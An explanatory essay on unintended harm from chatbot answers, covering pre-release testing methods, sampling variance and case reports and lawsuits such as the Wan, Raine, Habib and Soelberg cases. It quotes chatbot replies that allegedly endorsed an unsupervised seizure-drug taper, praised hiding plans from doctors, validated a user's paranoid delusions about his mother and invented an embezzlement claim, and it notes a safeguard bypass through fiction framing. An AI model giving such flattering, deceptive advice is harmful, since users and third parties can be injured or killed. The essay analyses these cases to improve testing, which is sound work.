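# Unintended harm from language model outputs, and why testing before release misses it

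## Unintended harm from a model's answers, and how models are tested before release

A large language model is a computer program that responds to text with text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, adjust it to give useful replies, and offer it to the public in products such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot. People use these products for homework and computer code, but also for questions about their health, money and families, where a bad answer can harm someone.

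Unintended harm is harm from a model's output that neither the developer nor the user (the person who writes the request, or prompt) intended. It differs from misuse, in which the user wants the model's help to cause harm. Developers test new models for both before release, which is called pre-deployment testing. In a misuse test, developers usually want the model to refuse, but a refusal may not help at all with unintended harm, because the user had a good reason to ask and still needs an answer.

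### A carer's question

A woman looking after her elderly mother asks a chatbot whether she can cut the dose of a prescribed medicine that makes her mother drowsy. Nothing in the request is suspect, but the chatbot's answer may be wrong. The right answer depends on which drug this is, what it is for and what else the mother takes, and with some drugs a sudden cut is more dangerous than the drowsiness. If the chatbot is wrong, the mother suffers. She is a third party, someone the output affects although she did not write the prompt.

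The case is invented, but the situation is ordinary. Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues (2026), in *How people use Copilot for Health*, analysed more than 500,000 health conversations from January 2026. One in seven of the questions about symptoms or existing conditions concerned somebody else, such as a child, a partner or an ageing parent. Medicines, supplements and treatments were the largest topic among the questions about living with a condition, at 18.5%. Carers also make medication errors without using a chatbot. Researchers in Finland visited 21 family carers at home for *Medication safety in family caregiving of older adults* and found medication errors in every family. A good answer could therefore prevent an error, but after a bad one it may be hard to tell what caused an injury.

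People often sort the risks of AI by whether anyone intended harm. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a plan from Google DeepMind, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) distinguish misuse, where the user intends harm, from misalignment, where the system knowingly acts against the developer's intent, and mistakes, where the system causes harm without knowing that it will. The carer's case looks like a mistake, but the line between mistakes and misalignment is blurry because Shah and colleagues count a bias instilled by training as a kind of knowledge. A definition based on what the developer and the user intended avoids having to decide what the model knew.

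Shah and colleagues then leave mistakes out of their plan. They argue that where there is no adversary, ordinary safety engineering, including testing, can drastically reduce the risk. They are concerned with harm on the scale of humanity, and their argument may well hold there. Whether it holds for one patient given the wrong dose depends on how good the testing is, and there is reason to doubt that testing has focused on the right problem. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) draw on their work looking for failures in Microsoft's products. They distinguish adversarial users, who try to get round a system's safeguards, from benign users, who trigger harmful content by accident. They think the benign case is probably worse even when the content is the same, and they complain that most safety research assumes hostile intent.

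### From prompt to outcome

Harm to the mother requires four steps. The daughter writes a prompt, the model produces an output, the daughter decides what to do, and her decision has an outcome for her mother. A harmful output is the text itself (or, with some systems, the action), while a harmful outcome is what then happens to a person. Either can occur without the other. The daughter may read a dangerous answer but ring the pharmacist and change nothing. She may also take a sound answer about asking for a lower dose as permission to halve the tablets that night.

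For harm that begins with a bad answer, the chain is a product of three probabilities:

P(injury) = P(harmful output) × P(she acts on it) × P(injury if she acts)

With invented figures of 5%, 50% and 10%, the result is 0.25%, or one injury for every 400 times somebody asks. Most tests estimate only the first factor. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes model-level, human-level and society-level evaluation; a test that scores answers is model-level. One exception is *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), which reports experiments on policy, finance and health in three countries that measured changes in participants' beliefs and behavior. But *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) acknowledges that nobody yet knows the scale of the health effects of chatbot advice.

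Even the first factor is hard to measure, because whether an output is harmful depends on who acts on it. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, define the safety of advice by what happens "when acted upon" by a particular person. They put general health and finance questions to three leading models and asked professionals to invent clients of low, medium and high vulnerability. Another model served as the grader, the person or system that labels outputs by a written rule. It scored each answer twice, once without the client's profile and once with it. For highly vulnerable clients, seeing the profile lowered the average score for the same answers from 5 out of 7 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). Adding up to five facts about the client to the prompt did not close the gap. The researchers did not formally validate the grader against human judges, so the direction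 of the result is more trustworthy than its size.

The same thing happens in real conversations. In *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) gave a grader model the relevant facts that users had disclosed in earlier chats. The share of health conversations rated high-risk rose by 13 to 17 percentage points, and about one in four of those that had looked safe in isolation turned out to be unsafe for the person asking. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella describe their scores as measures of risk rather than realised harm, since they had no record of what users did after the conversations.

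### Four routes to harm

The simplest way a chatbot can cause harm is by giving false information, such as telling the daughter that she can safely halve a drug that nobody should reduce abruptly. Researchers call an output a hallucination when it is fluent but has no support in the prompt, in any retrieved documents, or in the world. In *LAAF*, a review of who answers for such errors, Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) stress that an answer's tone does not reliably show whether it has support. The daughter therefore cannot tell from the tone that the advice is unsupported. In *RubRIX*, Goel, Lee and colleagues (2026) worked with clinicians on a scheme for grading answers to carers, and their example of inaccurate information is very close to her case: "You can stop the medication suddenly; it's not harmful."

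A model can also cause harm by agreeing with a harmful belief or plan. Suppose the daughter writes that doctors overmedicate old people and she has already decided to cut the dose. A model may praise her for trusting her instincts if it tends to put agreement or flattery ahead of the truth or the user's interests, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. Goel and colleagues list this as uncritical affirmation, separately from inaccuracy. They are right to separate the two, because an answer can encourage a bad plan without making a false statement. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post-mortem on an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, lists validating doubts and urging impulsive actions among the update's effects.

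A model can also fail to notice danger. New drowsiness in an old person can be a sign of something that needs a doctor that night, and even an accurate answer misses this if it deals only with the dose. The best-known figures come from Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They gave OpenAI's consumer health product 60 case descriptions written by clinicians, each in 16 variations, and asked how urgently the patient needed care. In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%), the product advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours when the patient should have gone to the emergency department.

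The 52% figure has not held up well as a general estimate of how often a chatbot overlooks an emergency. All 64 responses came from four case descriptions, two of asthma attacks and two of a diabetic crisis, and the product missed none of the textbook emergencies, such as stroke, in a supplementary test. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, ran the basic version of each case through six other models. With the original instructions, which required a single letter from A to D and forbade questions, the models under-rated the four emergencies 17% of the time. When they answered in ordinary prose, the figure was 50%, but every one of those "misses" was advice to see a doctor the same day, which the scoring scale had no category for. In both studies, most of the misses under the original instructions were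 asthma cases (28 of 33 in the first and all eight in the second), which suggests a weakness where the danger lies in how the illness is developing.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also tried adding a remark from family or friends that played down the symptoms. In borderline cases, this raised the share of responses with a changed urgency rating from 3% to 13%, though nearly all of the changed ratings stayed within the range the clinicians considered acceptable.

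The last route to harm is an action. Some systems, known as agents, can use tools to send messages, run programs or place orders. If the daughter's assistant has access to her mother's pharmacy account, it might change the repeat prescription itself. Shah and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs a power grid and burns out a line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judges that even leading agents are still unreliable enough to pose risks. Unlike the other routes, an action can cause harm without a human decision in between, so the daughter may have no chance to ring the pharmacist first.

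One answer can cause harm in several of these ways at once. Distinguishing them is still useful because a grader who checks facts will catch the false claim about the dose but may miss the flattery and the omitted warning sign.

### The checks before release

OpenAI has described the sequence of checks it used for ChatGPT in the spring of 2025, and announced changes to it at the same time. The checks are typical, though other developers may run them in a different order.

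| Check | What goes in | What it measures | Weight in the release decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluation | Fixed sets of prompts, with no live users | Ability in mathematics, coding and chat; personality; general usefulness | Evidence for launch |
| Expert spot checks | Conversations with the company's own specialists | Whether the model seems helpful, respectful and true to the company's stated principles | Advisory |
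| Safety evaluations | Mostly requests that a malicious user might make; also questions on health and suicide | Whether answers meet the company's safety standard | Can block a launch |
| Red teaming | Inputs that people inside and outside the company devise to provoke failures | Resistance to known harms; signs of new ones | Part of the safety review, for the most advanced models and risky new products |
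| A/B test | Ordinary use by a small number of real users | Thumbs up or down, preferences between two answers, patterns of use | Evidence for launch |

A model could go through all of these tests without anyone noticing a problem with its answer to the carer. An offline evaluation covers the carer's question only if someone included a similar question and wrote a scoring rule that takes the mother into account. A specialist who chats with the model for an afternoon may never pose as a carer. Safety evaluations include health questions, but the checks that could stop a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI also tested for hallucination, but used the results mainly to track overall progress, not to block a launch.

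Red teaming, the deliberate search for inputs or situations in which a model behaves harmfully, is the check that could most easily include the carer. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that standard test sets measure kinds of harm that are already defined, while red teamers can look for new ones. Their own team has played users in distress as well as attackers. A red team could also play the carer if it chose to and had the time.

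The A/B test comes closest to real life. The company gives the new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with those of everyone else. It is only loosely a pre-release check, since these users can already be harmed, and it records only their reactions. The daughter wanted permission to cut the dose. If the model gives it politely, she may well press the thumbs-up button, and if her mother has a seizure a week later, the company's figures won't connect the seizure to that answer.

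OpenAI itself decided whether to release a model, weighing results that could block a launch, results that favoured one, and informal opinions. It released the April 2025 update because users had approved of it, although some of its expert testers had felt that something was off.

### One prompt, many answers

All of these checks are also harder because a model has no single answer to a prompt. It builds its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given all the text so far, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often less likely tokens come up. A small early difference, such as "yes" instead of "it depends", can change the rest of the reply. The daughter might therefore get a safe answer tonight and a harmful one tomorrow,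 even if she types the same words.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 the same asthma emergency 25 times and required a one-letter reply. It chose the emergency department four times and something less urgent the other 21. When they let it reply in prose, all 25 answers recommended emergency care. A tester who tried the one-letter version once would have had about a one in six chance of concluding that the model handled the case correctly.

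Asking a model the same question repeatedly can help detect made-up answers, within limits. In a worked example from Chaturvedi and colleagues, ten answers to one clinical question fall into three groups by meaning, of seven, two and one. The entropy of that split, a measure of disagreement, is about 0.80. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and about 1.10 if the three meanings were equally common. A high value suggests that the model may be making things up, but a low value is weaker evidence that the answer is right, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

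The carer's risk depends on the elicitation probability, the chance that a given prompt produces a given behaviour when software samples the model's answer. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) treats harmful output as a probability that developers should estimate before they decide on release. Suppose the chance of a dangerous reply to the daughter's question is one in a hundred. A tester who tries the question once has a 99% chance of seeing a safe answer, but if ten thousand carers ask it, about a hundred will get a dangerous one.

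## Case reports and court filings: harm to the person who wrote the prompt

The carer asked on her mother's behalf, but many people ask a chatbot about themselves. Detailed accounts of harm to these people appear mostly in medical journals and lawsuits. A case report is a clinician's published account of one patient. A complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit, gives the plaintiffs' version of events before a court has tested it.

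### Two patients

Saenger, Hunger and colleagues (2024), in *Delayed diagnosis of a transient ischemic attack caused by ChatGPT*, describe a 63-year-old man with repeated spells of double vision. Four days before he reached their Swiss hospital, he had undergone catheter ablation, a heart procedure that carries a small risk of stroke. The specialist who performed it called the symptoms harmless but told him to see a general practitioner or go to the emergency department if they came back. When they did, he already suspected a stroke but hoped for an explanation that would save him the trip, so he asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, "Is it possible to have visual disturbance after catheter ablation?"

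ChatGPT answered that it was possible. It listed causes such as medication and blood pressure, advised him to tell his doctor, and added that in most cases the problem passes by itself. The part of the answer that Saenger and colleagues printed does not mention stroke. The man stayed at home until a third episode about 24 hours later, when he called an ambulance. His doctors diagnosed a transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of the brain's blood supply that can come before a full stroke. He went home after two days with different medication and no lasting damage.

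Nothing in ChatGPT's answer is plainly false, so a grader checking facts might well have passed it, but it left out the one explanation that needed urgent care. Saenger and colleagues then tried a different wording: "I have visual disturbances after catheter ablation. Could this be a stroke?" This time ChatGPT advised the user not to delay seeking care. The comparison is a little unfair, because the new wording supplies the diagnosis and reveals that somebody has the symptom now. But the patient had suspected a stroke and left it out of his question. A clinician writing test prompts would probably have included it and seen the better answer.

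The report's title attributes the delay to ChatGPT more firmly than the facts allow. A doctor had already reassured the man, and he wanted more reassurance. But the same doctor had told him what to do if the symptoms returned, and he followed the chatbot instead, later calling its answer a "valuable, precise and understandable risk assessment". ChatGPT probably contributed, but nobody can know whether he would have gone to hospital without it.

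*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) provides weaker evidence. It describes a 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history who came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating, and the hospital placed him under an involuntary psychiatric hold after he tried to escape. He had bromism, or bromide poisoning, which was common a century ago, when many over-the-counter remedies contained bromide. His bromide level was more than 200 times the top of the normal range. He spent three weeks in hospital and recovered.

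Once he was well enough to explain, he told his doctors that he had read about the dangers of table salt (sodium chloride) and had decided to remove chloride from his diet. He had consulted ChatGPT and read that bromide can take chloride's place. He then bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months. Eichenberger and colleagues think ChatGPT's answer was probably about some other purpose, such as cleaning. They never saw the conversation, so his exact question and ChatGPT's exact answer are unknown. When they asked GPT-3.5 what chloride can be replaced with, the answer included bromide and a note that context matters, but no specific health warning or question about why they wanted to know.

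Their retest shows that ChatGPT could give such an answer. It is weak evidence of what this man read, because he may have used GPT-4, his wording is lost, and the same prompt can produce different answers on different days. He also came up with the experiment himself. If ChatGPT contributed, it did so by naming a substance without finding out that he meant to eat it.

### Three families' lawsuits

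Lawsuits can show much more of the conversation. Bowen Wan, a Seattle software engineer with severe epilepsy, died in February 2026 at 31. Her parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 27 October. By then The New York Times had reviewed more than 270,000 messages between her and ChatGPT, according to Mint's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over GPT-4o's alleged role in woman's death*. The Indian Express' *When ChatGPT's medical advice led to tragedy*, a reprint of the Times investigation, gives many of the exchanges in order.

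Wan had learned in November 2025 that her employer would lay her off, and she needed a new job by mid-February to stay in the United States. She believed that lamotrigine, the drug that had reduced her seizures to a few a month, was slowing her speech. In January she asked ChatGPT about cutting her daily dose from 400 mg to 300 mg to help with interviews, and its reply called the idea reasonable. She asked about 200 mg, then about how fast and how low she could go, and it generated schedules. Her parents allege that she followed advice from GPT-4o, the model she was using, to go from 400 mg to zero in about 25 days without any doctor's approval. Her neurologist, Nicholas Poolos, told the Times that he would not have considered it for a patient with her history. Even when doctors approve stopping a seizure drug, patients come off it over months.

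During the taper, Wan described confusion, lost time and sensations like those of her earlier seizures, and ChatGPT often explained them as signs of recovery. Near the end, she asked whether she should start taking the drug again. ChatGPT replied, "Maintain 0 mg tomorrow", according to Hindustan Times' *Woman dies after ChatGPT allegedly advised her to reduce epilepsy medication*. She died on or about 12 February. The medical examiner recorded sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, a known complication of the disease.

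A test after her death found the drug in her blood at about a fifth of the lowest therapeutic level, which supports the account of the taper. The test cannot prove that she would have lived on her full dose, because the same complication also kills people who take their medicine. Her father knew that she had sometimes changed her medicines herself, so ChatGPT may not have given her the idea. But the record is far better than in the bromide case, because the messages show who proposed the schedule and that she followed it.

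The other two cases are suicides. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025, four months after the death of their son Adam, who was 16. *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025) recounts that Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork and was confiding in it within months. His parents allege that GPT-4o fostered his dependence on it, encouraged his suicidal thinking and discouraged him from letting his family find out. They also allege that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that the flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to over 20 a week by April. *Parents sue OpenAI after 16-year-old's suicide, say ChatGPT became his 'suicide coach'* (Business Today, 2025) reports that OpenAI confirmed the chat logs were authentic but said they did not reflect the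 "full context" of the model's responses.

Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old Lebanese boy, died on 22 April 2026, and his parents sued OpenAI that October. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) gives the family's account. In January he asked ChatGPT whether Stoicism was a cult, because he wanted to avoid getting involved in something harmful. His parents allege that over the next three months ChatGPT steered him from Marcus Aurelius towards nihilism and presented suicide in a harmful way, although it had been told his age. On 30 March he asked it directly about ending his life. Nobody alerted his parents, and he died 23 days later. The family says that police investigators found no history of mental illness and identified these long discussions as a contributing factor. A police finding would be independent evidence, but LBCI's only source for it is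 the family.

Other plaintiffs make similar claims. The family of a student who overdosed says the student had followed ChatGPT's advice on mixing drugs, and a former pastor says it steered him away from hospital while he had blood clots in his lungs. The Star's *After deaths, lawsuits against AI companies test a new strategy* (2026) reports that by May 2026 most of the suits against OpenAI had been joined in a California state court as the "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases". No court had ruled on the Wan allegations by the end of October 2026, according to City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper*.

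State governments have also sued OpenAI, starting with Florida in June 2026. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* reports that Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits on 14 October, accusing OpenAI of breaking consumer-protection laws by misleading people about ChatGPT's safety. According to Outlook India's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures*, the states also allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, that the risks to teenagers were foreseeable, and that OpenAI misled users about how well it had tested the product. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for young users and would keep improving them.

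A consumer-protection claim depends largely on what a company told the public, so the states might win even where a family could not prove what caused a death. But the states' suits refer to the families' wrongful-death cases, so anyone who counts both as evidence that ChatGPT injures people will count some deaths twice.

### Is it misuse?

OpenAI denied the Raines' allegations. It argued in its court response that, so far as the death had any "cause", Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to it (NBC News, quoted in Hindustan Times, *From murders to suicides*). OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had tried to get around its safeguards.

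"Misuse" is broader here than in safety testing, because OpenAI's list also includes use that breaks its rules and use that it did not plan for. The word "unforeseeable" matters a great deal in a product-liability case, because American courts generally expect manufacturers to allow for mistakes that customers will predictably make, such as standing on a chair to change a light bulb. Misuse is a much better defence when nobody could reasonably have expected it. In their complaint, the Raines therefore call Adam's death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices", a passage quoted in The Shortcut's *OpenAI is being sued for wrongful death*.

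The testing definition doesn't settle the case either, because it depends on the user's intent. A person planning suicide is, at that moment, trying to bring about harm. But Adam Raine first came to ChatGPT for help with homework, and even late in the conversations he wrote that he wanted someone to find out and try to stop him. If his parents are right, ChatGPT's replies helped form the intention that OpenAI now cites in its defence. Mathias Habib began by asking whether a philosophy was safe. A user's intent can change over months of such conversations, so anyone classifying them by intent has to choose which period to judge.

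Getting round a safeguard looks more like misuse because the user is deceiving the system, but the parties disagree about who first suggested doing so. The Raines say that ChatGPT told Adam it could provide information about suicide for "writing or word-building".

Wan's case fits the definition of unintended harm much better, because she wanted to speak more fluently at job interviews. OpenAI could still object that ChatGPT is not meant to manage anyone's medicines. According to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT*, when a reporter asked about the bromide poisoning, the company pointed to terms under which its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition. Such terms are a poor guide to what the company could foresee, because OpenAI has said that more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT health and wellness questions every week. It also launched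 a dedicated health product in January 2026, the same month Wan asked about her dose.

Her parents' lawyers also compare two of OpenAI's rules. The company's Model Spec, a public rulebook for how its models should behave, has a firm rule against reproducing copyrighted text that users cannot override, while its guidance against regulated medical advice has lower authority. The lawyers write that "Defendants knew how to build the guardrail Bowen needed", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. The Raines made a similar comparison with copyright. The comparison shows that OpenAI can impose firm limits, but a firm limit on all medication advice would also stop ChatGPT from giving carers the warning they need, that some drugs are dangerous to stop suddenly. A much narrower rule, against writing schedules for coming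 off a seizure drug without the prescriber, might have been enough here.

OpenAI responded publicly to the Wan suit by saying that she had used an older model which is no longer available, and that newer ones are better at recognising when someone needs urgent attention. This is relevant to whether the same thing could happen today, but it doesn't answer the claim about what happened to her. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from the consumer version of ChatGPT on 13 February, the day after she died. According to EURweb's *OpenAI Sued After Seattle Woman With Epilepsy Dies Following ChatGPT Medication Advice*, her family points to an October 2025 company report which found that GPT-5 handled emotional reliance and self-harm more safely. Emotional reliance may be part of Wan's case, but those results are little evidence of how either model handled doses.

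Developers will be able to reply in many future cases that the model involved has been withdrawn, because cases take a long time to become public. More than eight months passed between Wan's death and the lawsuit, and OpenAI had released GPT-4 well before the Swiss doctors published their report on GPT-3.5. If cases were set aside whenever the model had been replaced, hardly any would be left.

### Wan's chats as a test designer would read them

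A test designer could start by asking which of ChatGPT's replies were bad enough to fail on their own, and how much a grader would have needed to know to judge them. The exchanges below come from the Times investigation and Hindustan Times. The first, from months before the taper, is about an antidepressant.

| What Wan raised | ChatGPT's reply | What a grader needs in order to flag it |
|---|---|---|
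| Cutting up tablets "without telling the doctor" | "Yes, you can absolutely do that" | This exchange alone |
| Lowering lamotrigine from 400 mg to 300 mg | "entirely achievable in your current circumstances" | The name of the drug and what it is for |
| How fast and how low she could go | New schedules for reducing the dose | The name of the drug and the starting dose |
| Hiding the plan from her primary care doctor | A "solid avoidance strategy" | What she was hiding |
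| Sudden difficulty reading | Her brain was returning to "its own regulatory rhythm" | Her epilepsy and the recent dose cuts |
| A "strange, otherworldly" sensation | She could now think about "time, death and identity" | The same, plus the knowledge that this can be a seizure symptom |
| Whether to start the drug again | "Maintain 0 mg tomorrow" | The drug, the taper and the earlier symptoms |

An offline evaluation could have caught the first three if it had included prompts about changing a prescribed dose and failed any answer that endorsed the change without the prescriber. Graders would have needed to apply that rule carefully. ChatGPT did suggest consulting a physician at first, and a grader who gave full credit for that suggestion might have passed an answer that also endorsed the cut. Within hours, ChatGPT was instead praising the user for no longer "relying on a doctor's prescription".

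The later replies are harder to recognize as harmful. Without the history, the reply about time and death reads like a vague remark about philosophy. Tiredness can cause both difficulty reading and waking up in bed with no memory of going there, which Wan also reported. But in someone with epilepsy who is rapidly reducing her medicine, several such episodes in a row may mean that seizures are coming back. A grader who saw each message separately might mark down one or two replies as too breezy without recognizing an emergency.

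One danger is visible only in the whole conversation. The imaginary carer could ring a pharmacist before acting on a bad answer. Wan also had ways to check what she was told, including a neurologist, a primary care doctor, the offer of a blood test and a father who pleaded with her to listen to her doctors. ChatGPT told her that doctors' recommendations often came from "risk aversion" and praised her for keeping the plan from one of them. Her parents allege that it also praised her for declining the blood test, which could have shown how far her drug level had fallen. Each of these replies made it more likely that she would act on the next one. The chance that a user acts on an answer, one of the three probabilities in the product, therefore depends on what the model has already told the user, and a test of single answers leaves that out.

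A test for this would have to grade whole conversations. It might fail any conversation in which a user reports possible seizures after a dose cut and the model does not urge her to get medical help promptly. It might also fail a model that stops advising the user to see a doctor as the conversation goes on. An English test set could miss a weakness in Chinese, the language Wan used for at least some of her messages.

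Counting good answers would not be enough to test for these harms. The Times found that Wan raised concerns about the taper at least 158 times, and ChatGPT sometimes told her to speak to a medical professional. A tester who sampled a single reply could have drawn one of those. OpenAI's figure of more than 100 referrals to help in the Raine case has the same weakness, because it doesn't show what the other replies said. The Raine case also suggests that detection and response need separate tests. If the complaint is accurate, OpenAI's software repeatedly detected self-harm content in Adam's messages, yet the conversations continued.

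These cases look easier to catch in hindsight than they were, because reporters chose the table's quotations from hundreds of thousands of messages after they knew the outcome. A rule written to flag Wan's conversation would also need to be tested on ordinary conversations, to measure how often it flagged people who were merely tired.

### What one case can prove

A well-documented case is enough to justify writing a test if it shows that a kind of harm is possible and suggests how it happens. The Swiss case did both with a single exchange, in which a reassuring answer to a vaguely worded question kept a man at home.

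Proving cause is much harder, because it requires knowing what would have happened without the chatbot. It also requires showing both that the chatbot influenced what the person did and that this action caused the harm, and the evidence for one can be stronger than for the other. In Wan's case, the messages are strong evidence that ChatGPT shaped what she did, but linking the taper to her death depends on medical judgement about a disease that was already dangerous. The bromide patient's doctors could be confident that bromide made him ill, but they had only his account of ChatGPT's role. Psychiatric cases are uncertain at both steps. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025), who published a case of psychosis in a chatbot user, write that it remains unclear to what extent such reports reflect new illness or the worsening of an existing one.

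Cases also provide almost no information about how often harm happens. Two journal reports and a few dozen lawsuits could result from a very rare problem or a fairly common one that rarely becomes public. The rate of new lawsuits doesn't reliably track the rate of injuries either. Tech Justice Law, one of the groups representing the Habib family, announced that case and two others on the same day. A sudden rise in filings may reflect the work of a few law firms more than any change in the models. Court records also leave out the benefits, because people whom a chatbot sent to hospital in time have no reason to sue.

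Many injuries probably also go unrecorded. Wan's neurologist knew that his patients used chatbots, but he did not know that ChatGPT was helping her write her messages to him. The man with bromide poisoning at first told the hospital that he was taking no medicines or supplements, and his doctors learned that he had used ChatGPT only after treatment had cleared his mind enough for him to tell them.

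## Case reports and court filings: harm to people who did not write the prompt

The man with bromism could tell his doctors about ChatGPT once he had recovered, but a third party often knows nothing about the conversation that led to the harm, because it took place on somebody else's phone. The cases below became public because a user posted his chats, somebody checked a surprising claim, or nobody could find the precedents a lawyer had cited.

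An output can harm a third party in several ways. The user may act on it, as the carer might with bad advice about her mother's tablets. It may contain a false claim about a person or company. The user may pass it on as finished work to people who rely on it. Or the model may act directly through a tool.

### The Greenwich killing

In early August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg, 56, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, 83, and then himself at the house they shared in Old Greenwich, Connecticut. Soelberg, who had worked in the technology industry, had spent months talking to ChatGPT and had posted some of the conversations on social media. In December 2025, the executor of Adams's estate, First County Bank, sued OpenAI, Sam Altman and Microsoft. Edelson PC (2026), the law firm that brought the suit, describes it as the first wrongful-death case to tie a chatbot to a homicide.

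Courthouse News' *Bank sues OpenAI over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations* (2025) sets out the bank's allegations. Soelberg believed he was under constant surveillance, and he asked ChatGPT to decode ordinary things such as receipts, late deliveries and a blinking printer in his mother's home office. ChatGPT allegedly told him that the printer was "not just a printer" but a surveillance device, and that his mother knew about it. When he wrote that she and a friend had tried to poison him, ChatGPT allegedly treated this as part of an organised assassination plot. Legal Newsline's *Murderer’s estate blames talks with ChatGPT for his crime* adds that his mother, Adams, had been upset with him for switching the printer off.

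At one point Soelberg asked the model for a clinical evaluation of himself. Hagens Berman's *Lawsuit Filed Against OpenAI Following Murder-Suicide in Massachusetts*, a press release from his estate's lawyers, says the reply put his "Delusion Risk Score" at "Near zero". The release is advocacy, the lawyers chose the quotations, and the headline names the wrong state. But if this quotation is accurate, Soelberg was asking whether he was delusional, which gave the model a very clear opening to recommend a doctor.

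The allegations are much stronger on what Soelberg came to believe than on why he killed. According to The Blaze's *'Validated ... paranoid delusions about his own mother'* (2025), the public logs contain no evidence that he was planning to kill his mother or himself, and OpenAI had reportedly declined to give the plaintiffs the full history. When his estate's lawyers sued, they were still looking for the chats from the last days. Their complaint also says that his mental health had been declining since a divorce in 2018. The messages in Bowen Wan's case include the dose schedule that she went on to follow, whereas the known record in Soelberg's case shows ChatGPT agreeing for months that his mother was an enemy, followed by a gap before her death. ChatGPT may have given him the idea that she was dangerous, or strengthened a belief that he would have acted on anyway. The missing chats could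 help show which, though they may not settle it.

Soelberg's estate filed its own suit in federal court on 29 December, and OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss it because of the bank's case. Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026. According to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, he reasoned that two questions may have different answers: whether the model encouraged delusions in a way that caused Adams's death, and whether it did so in a way that caused her son's suicide. He did not rule on either. The distinction is useful to test designers because a model could learn to steer a user away from suicide and still confirm his belief that his mother is spying on him.

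The bank's case has moved slowly. On 3 February, a San Francisco Superior Court judge joined it to eleven others and paused them all until a trial judge took over (*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). OpenAI supported the move, while the bank and Matthew Raine opposed it. The lawyers who first asked for it described their cases as concerning "consumers injured or killed through use of" ChatGPT. That phrase does not fit Adams, who died after somebody else used ChatGPT. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* (2026) reported on 1 December that the San Francisco plaintiffs were still finding out whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible. Hindustan Times mentions a man in Belfast who reportedly killed his wife in the belief that robots were taking over the world, after hours of talking to ChatGPT, but OpenAI has not been sued over her death.

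### When the user already wanted to hurt someone

If a user asks a model for help injuring somebody, the case is misuse, even if the victim is innocent. The widow of a man who died in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT enabled the attack. Her complaint says that it "either defectively failed to connect the dots" or was never properly designed to recognise the threat. If she is right about the accused gunman's purpose, he intended the harm, and the alleged failure is that ChatGPT did not refuse or raise an alarm. *More Suits Filed Blaming ChatGPT In Canada School Shooting* (Field, 2026) reports 30 further suits, filed on 2 September by survivors of a school shooting in Canada who say that ChatGPT helped and encouraged the shooter to plan the attack.

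Some cases are harder to classify because nobody has established what the user intended. James Gates alleges in a California suit that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to kill him. Prosecutors had charged her but dropped the case in April 2026, citing insufficient evidence. If she had no such plan, she did not misuse ChatGPT, and its output may not have been harmful.

On the public record, Soelberg's conversations count as unintended harm, because he seems to have been asking about danger to himself. If the missing chats show him asking for help to attack his mother, those last conversations would count as misuse, but the months of conversation before them still would not. A test that checks whether a model refuses harmful requests would miss those earlier months, because a model has no reason to refuse a question about a blinking printer.

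### Falsehoods about a person or a firm

A false statement can harm the person it describes even when the user means no harm. Mark Walters, an American radio host who talks about gun rights, sued OpenAI over a conversation he took no part in. In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT about a gun-rights group's lawsuit, and the chatbot invented an accusation that Walters had embezzled the group's money. The journalist doubted the accusation, checked it and published nothing.

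In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI*. The judge held that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position, having seen ChatGPT's warnings about errors, would not have taken the output as fact. She also held that Walters had not shown OpenAI to be at fault, and that he could not recover damages. The result is sensible when the only reader was sceptical. But a warning to the user protects a third party only if the user heeds it, and Walters could not control who asked about him or how carefully they read the reply.

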